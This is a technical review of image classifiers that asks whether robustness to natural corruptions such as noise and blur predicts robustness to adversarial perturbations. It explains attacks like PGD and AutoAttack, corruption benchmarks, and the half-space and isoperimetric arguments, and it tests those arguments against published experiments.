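# Does robustness to natural image degradation predict robustness to worst-case perturbations?

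## The two kinds of robustness and what "predict" can mean

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives a picture a label from a fixed list. Its robustness is its ability to keep giving the right label when the picture changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers study two kinds of robustness. The first is robustness to natural degradation, which is ordinary damage that does not depend on the classifier, such as sensor noise, blur, fog, compression, partly hidden objects and cluttered scenes. The second is robustness to an attacker, who searches for a small change that makes a particular classifier fail. The most damaging change within a stated limit is a worst-case perturbation, and a picture altered to fool a classifier is an adversarial example.

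Many people expected robustness to degraded images to predict robustness to adversarial changes, most simply because human vision copes with both. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), people's accuracy fell only from 93% on whole objects to between 85% and 87% on partly covered ones, and adversarial changes are usually too small for a person to notice. For years, neural networks coped with neither. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), three well-known networks lost accuracy rapidly under twelve kinds of distortion that human observers handled well. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started from the finding that changes invisible to people fooled the best networks of the day with high probability. One might guess from this contrast that networks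 lack a single ingredient that would provide both kinds of robustness.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, gave a further reason to expect a link before testing whether one exists. Networks trained against attacks appear to rely on parts of the picture close to those people rely on, so they may also tolerate the degradations that people tolerate. But they also cited earlier work in which networks withstood random noise and still failed under attack.

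The best models have since caught up with people on distorted pictures, but they remain vulnerable to attacks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on distorted pictures, and in *LAION-C* (2025) models typically beat people when the distortion involved occlusion. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 networks built to resist attacks. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of untouched pictures correctly and 75.28% under the most commonly tested attack.

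### One set of errors, measured in two ways

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both kinds of robustness using the error set $E$, which contains every possible input that a classifier gets wrong, whether or not it looks like a photograph.

For corruption robustness, let $q$ be a distribution of degraded pictures: draw an ordinary test picture, then apply some random damage, such as Gaussian noise. Corruption robustness is the probability that a random draw is not an error,

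$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}[x \notin E].$$

For adversarial robustness, let $p$ be the distribution of clean pictures, $d(x, E)$ the distance from a picture $x$ to the nearest error, and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Adversarial robustness is the probability that the nearest error lies beyond the budget,

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[d(x, E) > \epsilon].$$

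A clean picture that the classifier gets wrong has distance zero and counts as a failure, so adversarial robustness cannot exceed accuracy on clean pictures.

Corruption robustness depends on how much of the space around a picture the errors fill, while adversarial robustness depends on how close the nearest error is. A thin region of errors right beside a picture hardly affects the error rate in noise, but it lets an attack succeed with a tiny perturbation. A large region further away can raise the error rate in noise while staying out of reach of small perturbations. The definitions alone don't link the two measures, so any link has to come from the shape that error sets actually have.

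Both definitions assume that the right label survives the change, which is usually true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small test with people and estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their original label. A network with human-level robustness would therefore score near 90% on these pictures.

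### Budgets and attacks

The size of a perturbation can be measured in different ways. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget caps the change to each number separately, usually at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, or eight of the 255 brightness levels. An l2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, commonly at 0.5, which is a little over two brightness levels per number when spread evenly over the image. A patch budget lets the attacker make any change inside a limited region and none outside it.

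Random noise is much larger than these budgets. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a typical l2 length of about 5.54, which is eleven times the l2 budget of 0.5 and about three times the longest change that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 permits. Unlike an attack, though, the noise is not aimed at causing an error.

A white-box attack uses the network's own architecture and weights. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label, and it needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the loss larger. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use for l-infinity budgets, the attack runs as follows:

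1. Start from the clean picture $x$, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every number by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever a number has left the budget, put it back at the edge (the "projection").
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, $\theta$ for the weights and $y$ for the right label,

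$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

With a budget of 8/255, a colour value that starts at level 100 must stay between 92 and 108. It can cross that range in eight steps of two levels each. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten such steps when they generate attacks for training and forty when testing. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the same idea with a single step.

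PGD searches for a perturbation within the budget that makes the network err. If it finds one, the network is not robust on that picture, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on adversarial robustness, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues had some grounds for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single pictures and the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that much worse points were hard to find by following gradients.

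That reassurance fails when the gradients are useless to an attacker, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some of the defences contained operations with no usable derivative, some injected randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper lists warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack failing even when allowed perturbations of any size. Passing such checks does not rule out gradient masking, according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Ford and colleagues suggest another check that bears directly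 on the main question, which is to test the defence in Gaussian noise. None of the masked defences they tried did any better there than an undefended network.

The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can tune them badly. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size and differ in their loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The ensemble found lower robustness than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published networks, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them and more than thirty for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence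 kept 89.48% accuracy against the PGD version with the ordinary loss and 0% against the other version. An accuracy measured by plain PGD may therefore reflect real robustness or only the failure of that attack.

Even the good numbers look low to a newcomer. These are Bunzel's averages over the defended networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has tiny pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

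| Test set and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The first two rows use the same pictures, and only the budget differs. An adversarial accuracy without its budget means very little.

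### The corruption benchmarks

For natural degradation the standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the ImageNet validation pictures. They applied fifteen corruptions, each at five severities:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
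- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C is the same idea on CIFAR-10. The rules allow training on other distortions and discourage training on the test corruptions themselves.

Papers score corruption robustness in several ways. Some report plain accuracy averaged over corruptions and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich prefer the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's summed errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early deep network, and then averages over the fifteen corruptions. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the widely used ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Other papers divide accuracy on corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. A network that falls from 90% to 63% has a ratio of 0.70 and one that falls from 70%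 to 56% has a ratio of 0.80, but the first still labels more corrupted pictures correctly.

File format matters too. A network tested by Ford and colleagues scored 57% under the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the published files, which also have slight JPEG compression.

No corruption in the list hides part of an object or surrounds it with distracting ones, though snow and frost come nearest. Laugros and colleagues criticized ImageNet-C early on for including three noises and four blurs but no occlusions, translations or rotations. For their own test set, they kept one noise and one blur because training on any one noise largely protected against the others and the blurs behaved alike. They also added square masks covering 5% to 15% of the picture. Reports on whether robustness to "common corruptions" goes with adversarial robustness therefore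 usually concern noise, blur, weather and compression. Extending their results to occlusion and clutter requires separate evidence.

### Three senses of "predict"

Researchers have made three different claims under the heading that one robustness predicts the other.

1. The geometric sense concerns a single network. Its error rate in random noise fixes, at least roughly, how far away its nearest error lies. This would follow if errors near a picture filled one side of a flat boundary, and Ford and colleagues argue that real networks come close to that.
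2. The training sense concerns an intervention. Train a network to improve one kind of robustness, and the other improves as well.
3. The ranking sense concerns a population. Line up many networks, and those that rank higher on one kind of robustness tend to rank higher on the other.

Two training methods come up constantly in tests of the training sense. Gaussian augmentation adds random Gaussian noise to the training pictures. Adversarial training runs an attack, usually PGD, on the training pictures again and again as the weights change, and fits the network to the results. Formally it looks for weights that minimise the average of the worst loss within the budget $S$,

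$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Laugros and colleagues tested the training sense by training networks for one kind of robustness and scoring them on the other. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking sense in *Beyond Accuracy* by scoring 326 published ImageNet networks. Their adversarial score combines accuracy under FGSM and PGD, and their corruption score is accuracy on ImageNet-C. They divide both by clean accuracy so that a network doesn't score higher on both just because it is more accurate overall.

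The ranking sense can hold while the training sense fails. Suppose four networks, A to D, differ only in that each was trained on more images than the one before, and that training on more images improves accuracy and both kinds of robustness. Then someone retrains network B on noisy images.

| Network | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 15% |
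| C | 60% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 25% |
| B, retrained on noise | 68% | 14% |

The two rankings agree perfectly for networks A to D. Retraining adds eighteen points on corrupted pictures and nothing under attack, so for this intervention, robustness to corruption does not predict robustness to attack in the training sense. With the retrained network included, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is still 0.7. The correlation came from the amount of training data, which affected both columns. Noise training does not change that amount. Someone choosing among published networks could reasonably use the ranking, but training on noisy pictures would not give them a defence against attacks.

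### Recurrence and unrolling

The human comparison also suggested recurrence as a possible missing ingredient. A feedforward network passes a picture through its layers once, from first to last. A recurrent network also has connections within a layer (lateral) or from later layers back to earlier ones (feedback), so it processes the same picture over several time steps. Biological vision has many such connections. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds to limit the influence of these connections and keep the comparison with feedforward networks fair. Recurrence over a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a deeper feedforward network, in which a layer that runs for five steps becomes five layers in a row with the same weights. An attacker can compute gradients through all five, so recurrence alone does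 not protect a network from white-box attacks. It can, however, make those attacks fail even when the network is not robust, because, as Athalye and colleagues observe, unrolling repeated computation produces an extremely deep network whose gradients may vanish or explode. A recurrent network that survives PGD may therefore be robust or may only have bad gradients, and an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, is one way to find out which.

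## The geometric argument from errors in Gaussian noise to nearby adversarial examples

The geometric sense of "predict" rests on the half-space model that Ford and colleagues used. Under this model, a network that fails on 1% of heavily noisy copies of an image must also fail on some image almost identical to the original, so adversarial examples look unsurprising. The argument depends on the boundary of the error region being flat.

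### The half-space formula

Let $x_0$ be a clean picture that the network labels correctly, and let $D = d(x_0, E)$ be its distance to the nearest error. In the half-space model, the error set $E$ is everything beyond a flat boundary. The shortest path to it is perpendicular to the boundary, along a unit vector $w$. Gaussian noise $\delta$ adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the picture's $n$ numbers.

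1. The noisy picture $x_0 + \delta$ is an error exactly when the noise moves it further than $D$ along $w$, that is, when $w \cdot \delta > D$. Movement in any other direction runs parallel to the boundary and changes nothing.
2. The quantity $w \cdot \delta$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. Because $w$ has length 1, the sum is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is.
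3. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $t$. The error rate in noise is then $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$.
4. Solving for the distance gives

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The minus sign is there because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

Ford and colleagues give an example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image, less than half the usual l2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, images with this much noise are typically 5.54 from the clean image, more than twenty times as far.

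The dimension $n$ does not appear in the formula, but it determines the length of the noise. The squared length is a sum of $n$ terms that average $\sigma^2$ each, so the typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. With three numbers instead of 3,072, the typical length would be only 0.17, and the nearest error, at 0.23, would be further away than most noisy samples. With 3,072 numbers, only about one part in 3,072 of the noise's squared length lies along $w$, and the rest lies in directions that have no effect, whereas an attacker puts the whole perturbation along $w$. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, noise with the same $\sigma$ has a typical length of 38.8. The nearest error is still at 0.23, which is 167 times closer than a typical noisy sample.

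Noisy copies of the clean image $x_0$ lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ centred on $x_0$. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever equator one chooses. A plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must therefore pass very near $x_0$.

The formula also gives the accuracy in noise that a network needs for a given distance. Suppose the nearest error is to lie 0.5 away. At $\sigma = 0.1$ that is five standard deviations, and the error rate must be $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million. To confirm a rate that low for a single picture, with 95% confidence, a tester would need about ten million noisy copies without one error. A thousand copies would usually contain no errors even if the boundary were only 0.35 away. Stronger noise makes the same boundary much easier to detect:

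| Noise level $\sigma$ | Typical length of the noise on CIFAR-10 | Error rate if a flat boundary lies 0.5 away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 15.9% |

But the boundary then has to stay flat much further out. Larger distances to the nearest error require extremely low error rates at any noise level. Ford and colleagues calculate that a distance above 5.0 requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$ even at $\sigma = 0.6$. They infer that strong l2 robustness on ImageNet will probably require a network that is almost perfect in heavy noise, or one whose boundary is far from flat.

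### From random noise to a partly random attacker

The same relation can be used to predict robustness to noise from the distance to the nearest error. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier withstands random noise about $\sqrt{n}$ times longer than the smallest perturbation that fools it. The exact factor depends on how many errors one tolerates, so saying that a classifier "withstands" noise means little without an error rate. With a tolerance of 1%, their bounds put the length of the noise between 0.31 and 1.07 times $\sqrt{n}\,D$, and the half-space formula gives 0.43. With a tolerance of zero, the two kinds of robustness are equal, because noise only slightly longer than $D$ has some chance of causing an error.

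Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, filled in the ground between noise and attack. They imagined an attacker who receives a random $m$-dimensional subspace, meaning $m$ randomly chosen directions and all their combinations, and may pick the worst perturbation inside it. If $m = 1$, the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, which amounts to random noise. If $m = n$, the attacker is unrestricted. The direction $w$ that points straight at the boundary keeps only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of its length when projected onto a random subspace, so the attacker has to go further by the inverse factor:

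$$\text{smallest perturbation in the subspace} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\; D.$$

For a flat boundary, their theorem makes this precise, with constants close to 1 once $m$ reaches a few hundred. For $m = 1$, the constants are unavoidably loose because a single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

Here is what the relation gives for a CIFAR-10 picture ($n = 3{,}072$) whose nearest error lies 0.23 away:

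| Freedom of the attacker | Dimensions $m$ | Factor $\sqrt{n/m}$ | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 3,072 | 1 | 0.23 |
| A random 1% of the dimensions | 31 | about 10 | 2.3 |
| One random direction | 1 | 55 | 12.9 |

The last row agrees with the half-space formula. Gaussian noise of length 12.9 has a $\sigma$ of 0.23, which puts the boundary one standard deviation away, so the classifier mislabels about 16% of noisy copies.

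In the middle row, an attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times longer than an unrestricted attacker does. Noise that is almost entirely random but slightly aimed is therefore far more dangerous than entirely random noise. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated the effect by limiting the perturbation to combinations of shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which spanned about one dimension in 228. A network labelled the resulting picture a pineapple, although it looked the same as the original. As they acknowledged, this subspace was not random, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

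### How flat the boundary has to be

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved ones. Take a point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying entirely on one side. Do this for both sides, keep the smaller ball, and repeat for every point of the boundary. If the smallest radius found is $R$, the curvature is $\kappa = 1/R$. A flat boundary has curvature zero. The relation above survives, up to constant factors, provided that

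$$\kappa D \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{n},$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant, never below 1, that depends on $m$ and on the confidence one wants. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately. Sharp corners where several classes meet do no harm.

This condition is strict. For an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions, $R$ must be at least 500 times $D$. If the nearest error is 0.23 away, $R$ must be at least 116, but the longest straight line between two possible CIFAR-10 images, from all black to all white, is only 55. For a single random direction, $R$ must be more than 15,000 times $D$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network could violate it and still follow the $\sqrt{n/m}$ relation.

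Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, replaced the curvature condition with a looser one, a "locally approximately flat" boundary. They place two parallel planes at distances $(1-\gamma)D$ and $(1+\gamma)D$ from the image, where $D$ is the distance to the closest boundary point. Within a neighbourhood of the image, every point before the first plane must get the image's label, and every point beyond the second must get a different one. Between the planes, the boundary can have any shape. The bounds for flat boundaries then loosen only by the factors $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. However, these conditions must hold about as far out as the noise reaches, which is on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ times further than the boundary.

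Franceschi and colleagues also analyzed noise drawn uniformly from several shapes, which can model sparse specks or rounding errors, and Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which allows some pixels to be noisier than others or to vary together. Their main result is that the $\sqrt{n}$ gap remains for typical boundary directions, though it is not guaranteed for all of them. In the extreme case, a classifier depends on a single pixel. If the noise draws every pixel's change from the same range, the problem becomes one-dimensional, and random noise causes an error about as easily as an attack does.

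This matters for natural degradation. With covariance $\Sigma$, step 2 of the derivation changes, because $w \cdot \delta$ now has standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. The formula becomes

$$D = -\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For equal and independent noise on every pixel, the square root is $\sigma$ regardless of the boundary's orientation. For any other noise it depends on $w$, so the error rate alone doesn't determine the distance. Two networks could have the same error rate in patchy or smoothly varying noise but very different distances to their nearest errors. These formulas don't describe blur, fog or occlusion, which change a picture in ways that depend on its content or cover part of it.

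### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Ford and colleagues analyze noisy images with a classical theorem that holds whatever the shape of the error set. The theorem, which they take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell, is the Gaussian counterpart of the fact that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. Among all sets that Gaussian noise hits with probability $\mu$, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by a distance $\epsilon$ in every direction.

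Let noisy pictures come from a Gaussian distribution around $x_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\mu$ be the share of them that the network gets wrong. Then, for any error set $E$ and any margin $\epsilon$, the share of noisy pictures within $\epsilon$ of an error is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

This expression reaches one half when $\epsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So if $\epsilon^*$ is the median distance from a noisy picture to its nearest error, and $\mu$ is below one half,

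$$\epsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality when the errors form a half-space. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47 of one. No choice of architecture or training method can escape this. Anyone who wants noisy pictures to have a median distance of 0.5 must bring the error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ down to about 3 in 10 million.

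The right-hand side is the half-space formula again, but the theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from typical noisy pictures, whereas adversarial robustness is usually measured from the clean picture. Ford and colleagues state this difference explicitly. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.1$, the noisy pictures lie in a thin shell around the clean one, almost all at a distance between 5.3 and 5.8. The noise essentially never lands near the clean picture itself, so the theorem does not show that the clean picture has an error nearby.

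### Two error sets that break the inference

Two hypothetical error sets, both with $n = 3{,}072$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, show how inaccurate the half-space formula can be when the boundary is not flat.

Suppose the network is right everywhere except inside a ball of radius 0.01, centred 0.05 away from the clean picture. The nearest error is then 0.04 away, so an attacker with the usual l2 budget of 0.5 can reach it. But the chance that Gaussian noise lands in the ball is smaller than one in $10^{7000}$. The network is therefore almost perfectly robust to this noise but has no adversarial robustness on this picture.

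A network could be right everywhere inside a large ball centred on the clean picture and wrong everywhere outside it. If 1% of noisy pictures fall outside, the radius is about 5.7, because the lengths of the noise vary so little. The half-space formula would give a distance of 0.23 for this error rate, but the error nearest to the clean picture is 5.7 away, about 25 times further. The isoperimetric inequality still holds. A typical noisy picture is 5.54 from the centre and so only about 0.16 from the edge of the ball, which is within the bound of 0.23.

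Much milder departures from flatness also spoil the inference. A ball of errors with radius $R$ curves away from the flat plane that touches it. At a sideways distance $s$ the gap between plane and ball is about $s^2/(2R)$. Noisy pictures sit about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ to the side, so noise hits the ball about as often as it would hit a flat boundary at distance

$$D + \frac{n\sigma^2}{2R}.$$

If $R = 80$, the boundary would look flat at this scale, but the extra term is 0.19. If the ball begins 0.04 from the clean picture, noise produces errors about 1% of the time, and the half-space formula gives a distance of 0.23, nearly six times too large. If the boundary has the same radius but bends the other way, wrapping around the picture, the extra term is subtracted, and an error rate of 1% corresponds to a true distance of about 0.42. The same error rate in noise is therefore compatible with distances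 that differ by a factor of ten. For the formula to be accurate to within 10% at this distance, the radius would have to be around 660. High dimension magnifies the effect of small departures from flatness, just as it widens the gap between noise and attack.

Real classifiers can have both kinds of error set. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard trained support vector machines to tell handwritten fours from fives. Those with an RBF kernel often assigned small pockets of the space to one class and everything else to the other. Noise added to a picture in the larger class may never reach a pocket, so the noise level the classifier tolerates can be infinite. The paper therefore does not report a noise robustness figure for these machines. The average distance to an adversarial example was still finite, at 0.16 or 0.32 depending on the kernel's width, for pictures scaled to have length 1.

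Whether the decision boundaries of neural networks on photographs are flat enough for the formula to apply must therefore be measured. The formula also applies to randomized smoothing, even if the network's boundaries are not flat. This method classifies a picture by majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies, and the formula gives a distance within which the result of the vote is guaranteed not to change.

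### Theorems that assume something about the pictures instead

Another group of theorems bounds the distance from clean images to the nearest error without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. These theorems rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of some high-dimensional distributions to put most of their probability close to any set that is not too small. They start from the error rate on ordinary test data rather than in noise, and they require assumptions about how the data are distributed.

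Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which every detail is known. The data are random points on two spheres with a shared centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if any classifier is right with probability $p$ on the inner sphere, with $p$ at least one half, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of

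$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Errors are farthest from a random point, on average, when they form a cap, the piece of the sphere that a half-space cuts off. Even then, on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, a classifier with 99% accuracy has an average distance of only about 0.10 from a random point to the nearest error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. To double the distance to the nearest error, the classifier has to lower its error rate from 1 in 100 to fewer than 2 in a million.

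The networks Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit. One of them made no mistakes on 20 million fresh points, yet a version of PGD that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The result does not make adversarial examples inevitable, because the bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors anywhere on the spheres. They obtained such a classifier by training a simpler network, whose units square their inputs, on 50 million points. When they trained it on only a million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but it had adversarial examples.

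*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that a similar result holds for many data distributions besides the sphere. If the data are concentrated and the classifier errs on a fixed share of them, even 1 in 100, then expanding the error set to include all points within a modest distance makes it cover half of the data, and expanding it again makes it cover nearly all. An attacker can therefore turn almost any input into an error with a change that is small relative to the input's size. For example, if the $n$ coordinates of an input are drawn independently, changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them is enough. Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) belongs to the same line of work, which Ford and colleagues summarise as deriving upper limits on adversarial robustness from test error for certain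 distributions.

The assumption is hard to defend for photographs. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so they are not independent draws, and photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images are concentrated in the required sense, but noted that the limits for Gaussian data might carry over if a smooth function could generate photographs from Gaussian random numbers. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that the distribution of the data matters. It also uses a high-dimensional sphere, but allows each class to occupy only a small part of it. A fairly robust classifier exists when both classes are confined in this way, but when only one is, small perturbations can fool one natural classifier on every point of that class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, likewise concludes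 that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images may lie close to a structured surface inside the space of all possible pictures.

Experience with trained networks also seems to conflict with these theorems. Adversarial training usually makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean pictures, whereas the theorems imply that robustness requires low test error. Ford and colleagues see no contradiction, because the limits could exist while today's networks remain well short of them. They could check how close networks come to the limit for Gaussian noise around a single picture, because that distribution is known exactly.

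## Tests of the geometric argument on trained networks

Ford and colleagues made that check in 2019 on five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 classifiers: one with ordinary training, one with Gaussian augmentation up to $\sigma = 0.4$, and the adversarially trained network published by Mądry and colleagues. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, with and without Gaussian augmentation. No robust ImageNet network was publicly available. For each test image they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each, and took the median distance to an error. The medians were close to the largest that the isoperimetric inequality allows given each network's error rate in noise. The adversarially trained network had larger distances than the ordinary one mainly because it made fewer errors in noise. PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the true medians may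 be lower.

That result concerns pictures that already contain noise. Whether the half-space formula also holds for clean pictures needed a separate test.

### Noise tolerance against attack distance

For each clean test picture, Ford and colleagues searched for the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies. They then ran PGD from the clean picture and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. If the boundary is flat, that distance should be 2.33 times $\sigma$, so a plot of distance against $\sigma$ should follow a straight line.

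Most points lay near the line predicted by the formula, for ordinary and noise-trained networks on both datasets. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training each increased both noise tolerance and distance to the nearest error, but augmentation increased noise tolerance more and adversarial training increased distance more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, and its errors were further away than predicted.

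Each point in the plot shows the medians of 50 pictures, so it gives little information about any one of them. The attack was limited to a distance of 1, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.43 on the line, so the plot contains no information about larger distances. PGD may also miss closer errors, so a group that appears on the line may belong below it. This could also explain some of the adversarially trained network's apparent advantage.

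For about 40% of test images, a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ still misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies. If the decision boundaries were flat, each of these images would have an error within an l2 distance of 0.31, well inside the usual budget of 0.5.

### Slices through image space

Ford and colleagues also plotted the network's labels on two-dimensional slices of image space. Each slice passes through a clean image, an error found with random noise, and an error found with PGD. In the two slices they featured, both errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge.

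| Picture | Noise level $\sigma$ | Share of noisy copies in error | Distance predicted by the formula | Distance PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (a panda) | 0.08 | 0.1%, as "miniature poodle" | 0.246 | 0.189 |
| CIFAR-10, featured | 0.04 | 0.21% as printed, as "frog" | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, appendix | 0.05 | about 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

The prediction in the last row comes from applying the formula to the reported error rate. In the second row, an error rate of 0.21% at $\sigma = 0.04$ gives a distance of 0.115, but the printed prediction of 0.081 matches an error rate of 2.1%, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. PGD found its error at 1.4 times the predicted distance if the error rate is correct, or 2 times if the printed prediction is correct.

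The 0.189 for the panda comes from an attack that targeted the label "miniature poodle". When Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur. That is ten times closer than the formula predicted from the poodle errors. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, noise at this level would push about 38% of copies across it. The 0.1% includes only copies labeled as poodles, so we can't tell from it whether that happened. The slice therefore supports the half-space model for one wrong class, but doesn't test it for the nearest error overall.

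In the appendix example, Ford and colleagues averaged many noise errors. Each error lay about 2.8 from the clean picture, and almost all of that length was random, so averaging largely cancelled the random parts. The average was still an error, at a distance of only 0.33. If the errors had been scattered in unrelated pockets, there would be no reason to expect their average to be an error. The noise errors must have shared a direction, as they would behind a flat boundary.

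Some slices are less tidy. In one, the PGD error and the noise error have different labels. In another, drawn through the clean picture and two noise errors, the boundary does not come near the clean picture. A flat boundary would also look far away in this slice, because the plane through the clean picture and two random errors barely tilts towards the boundary.

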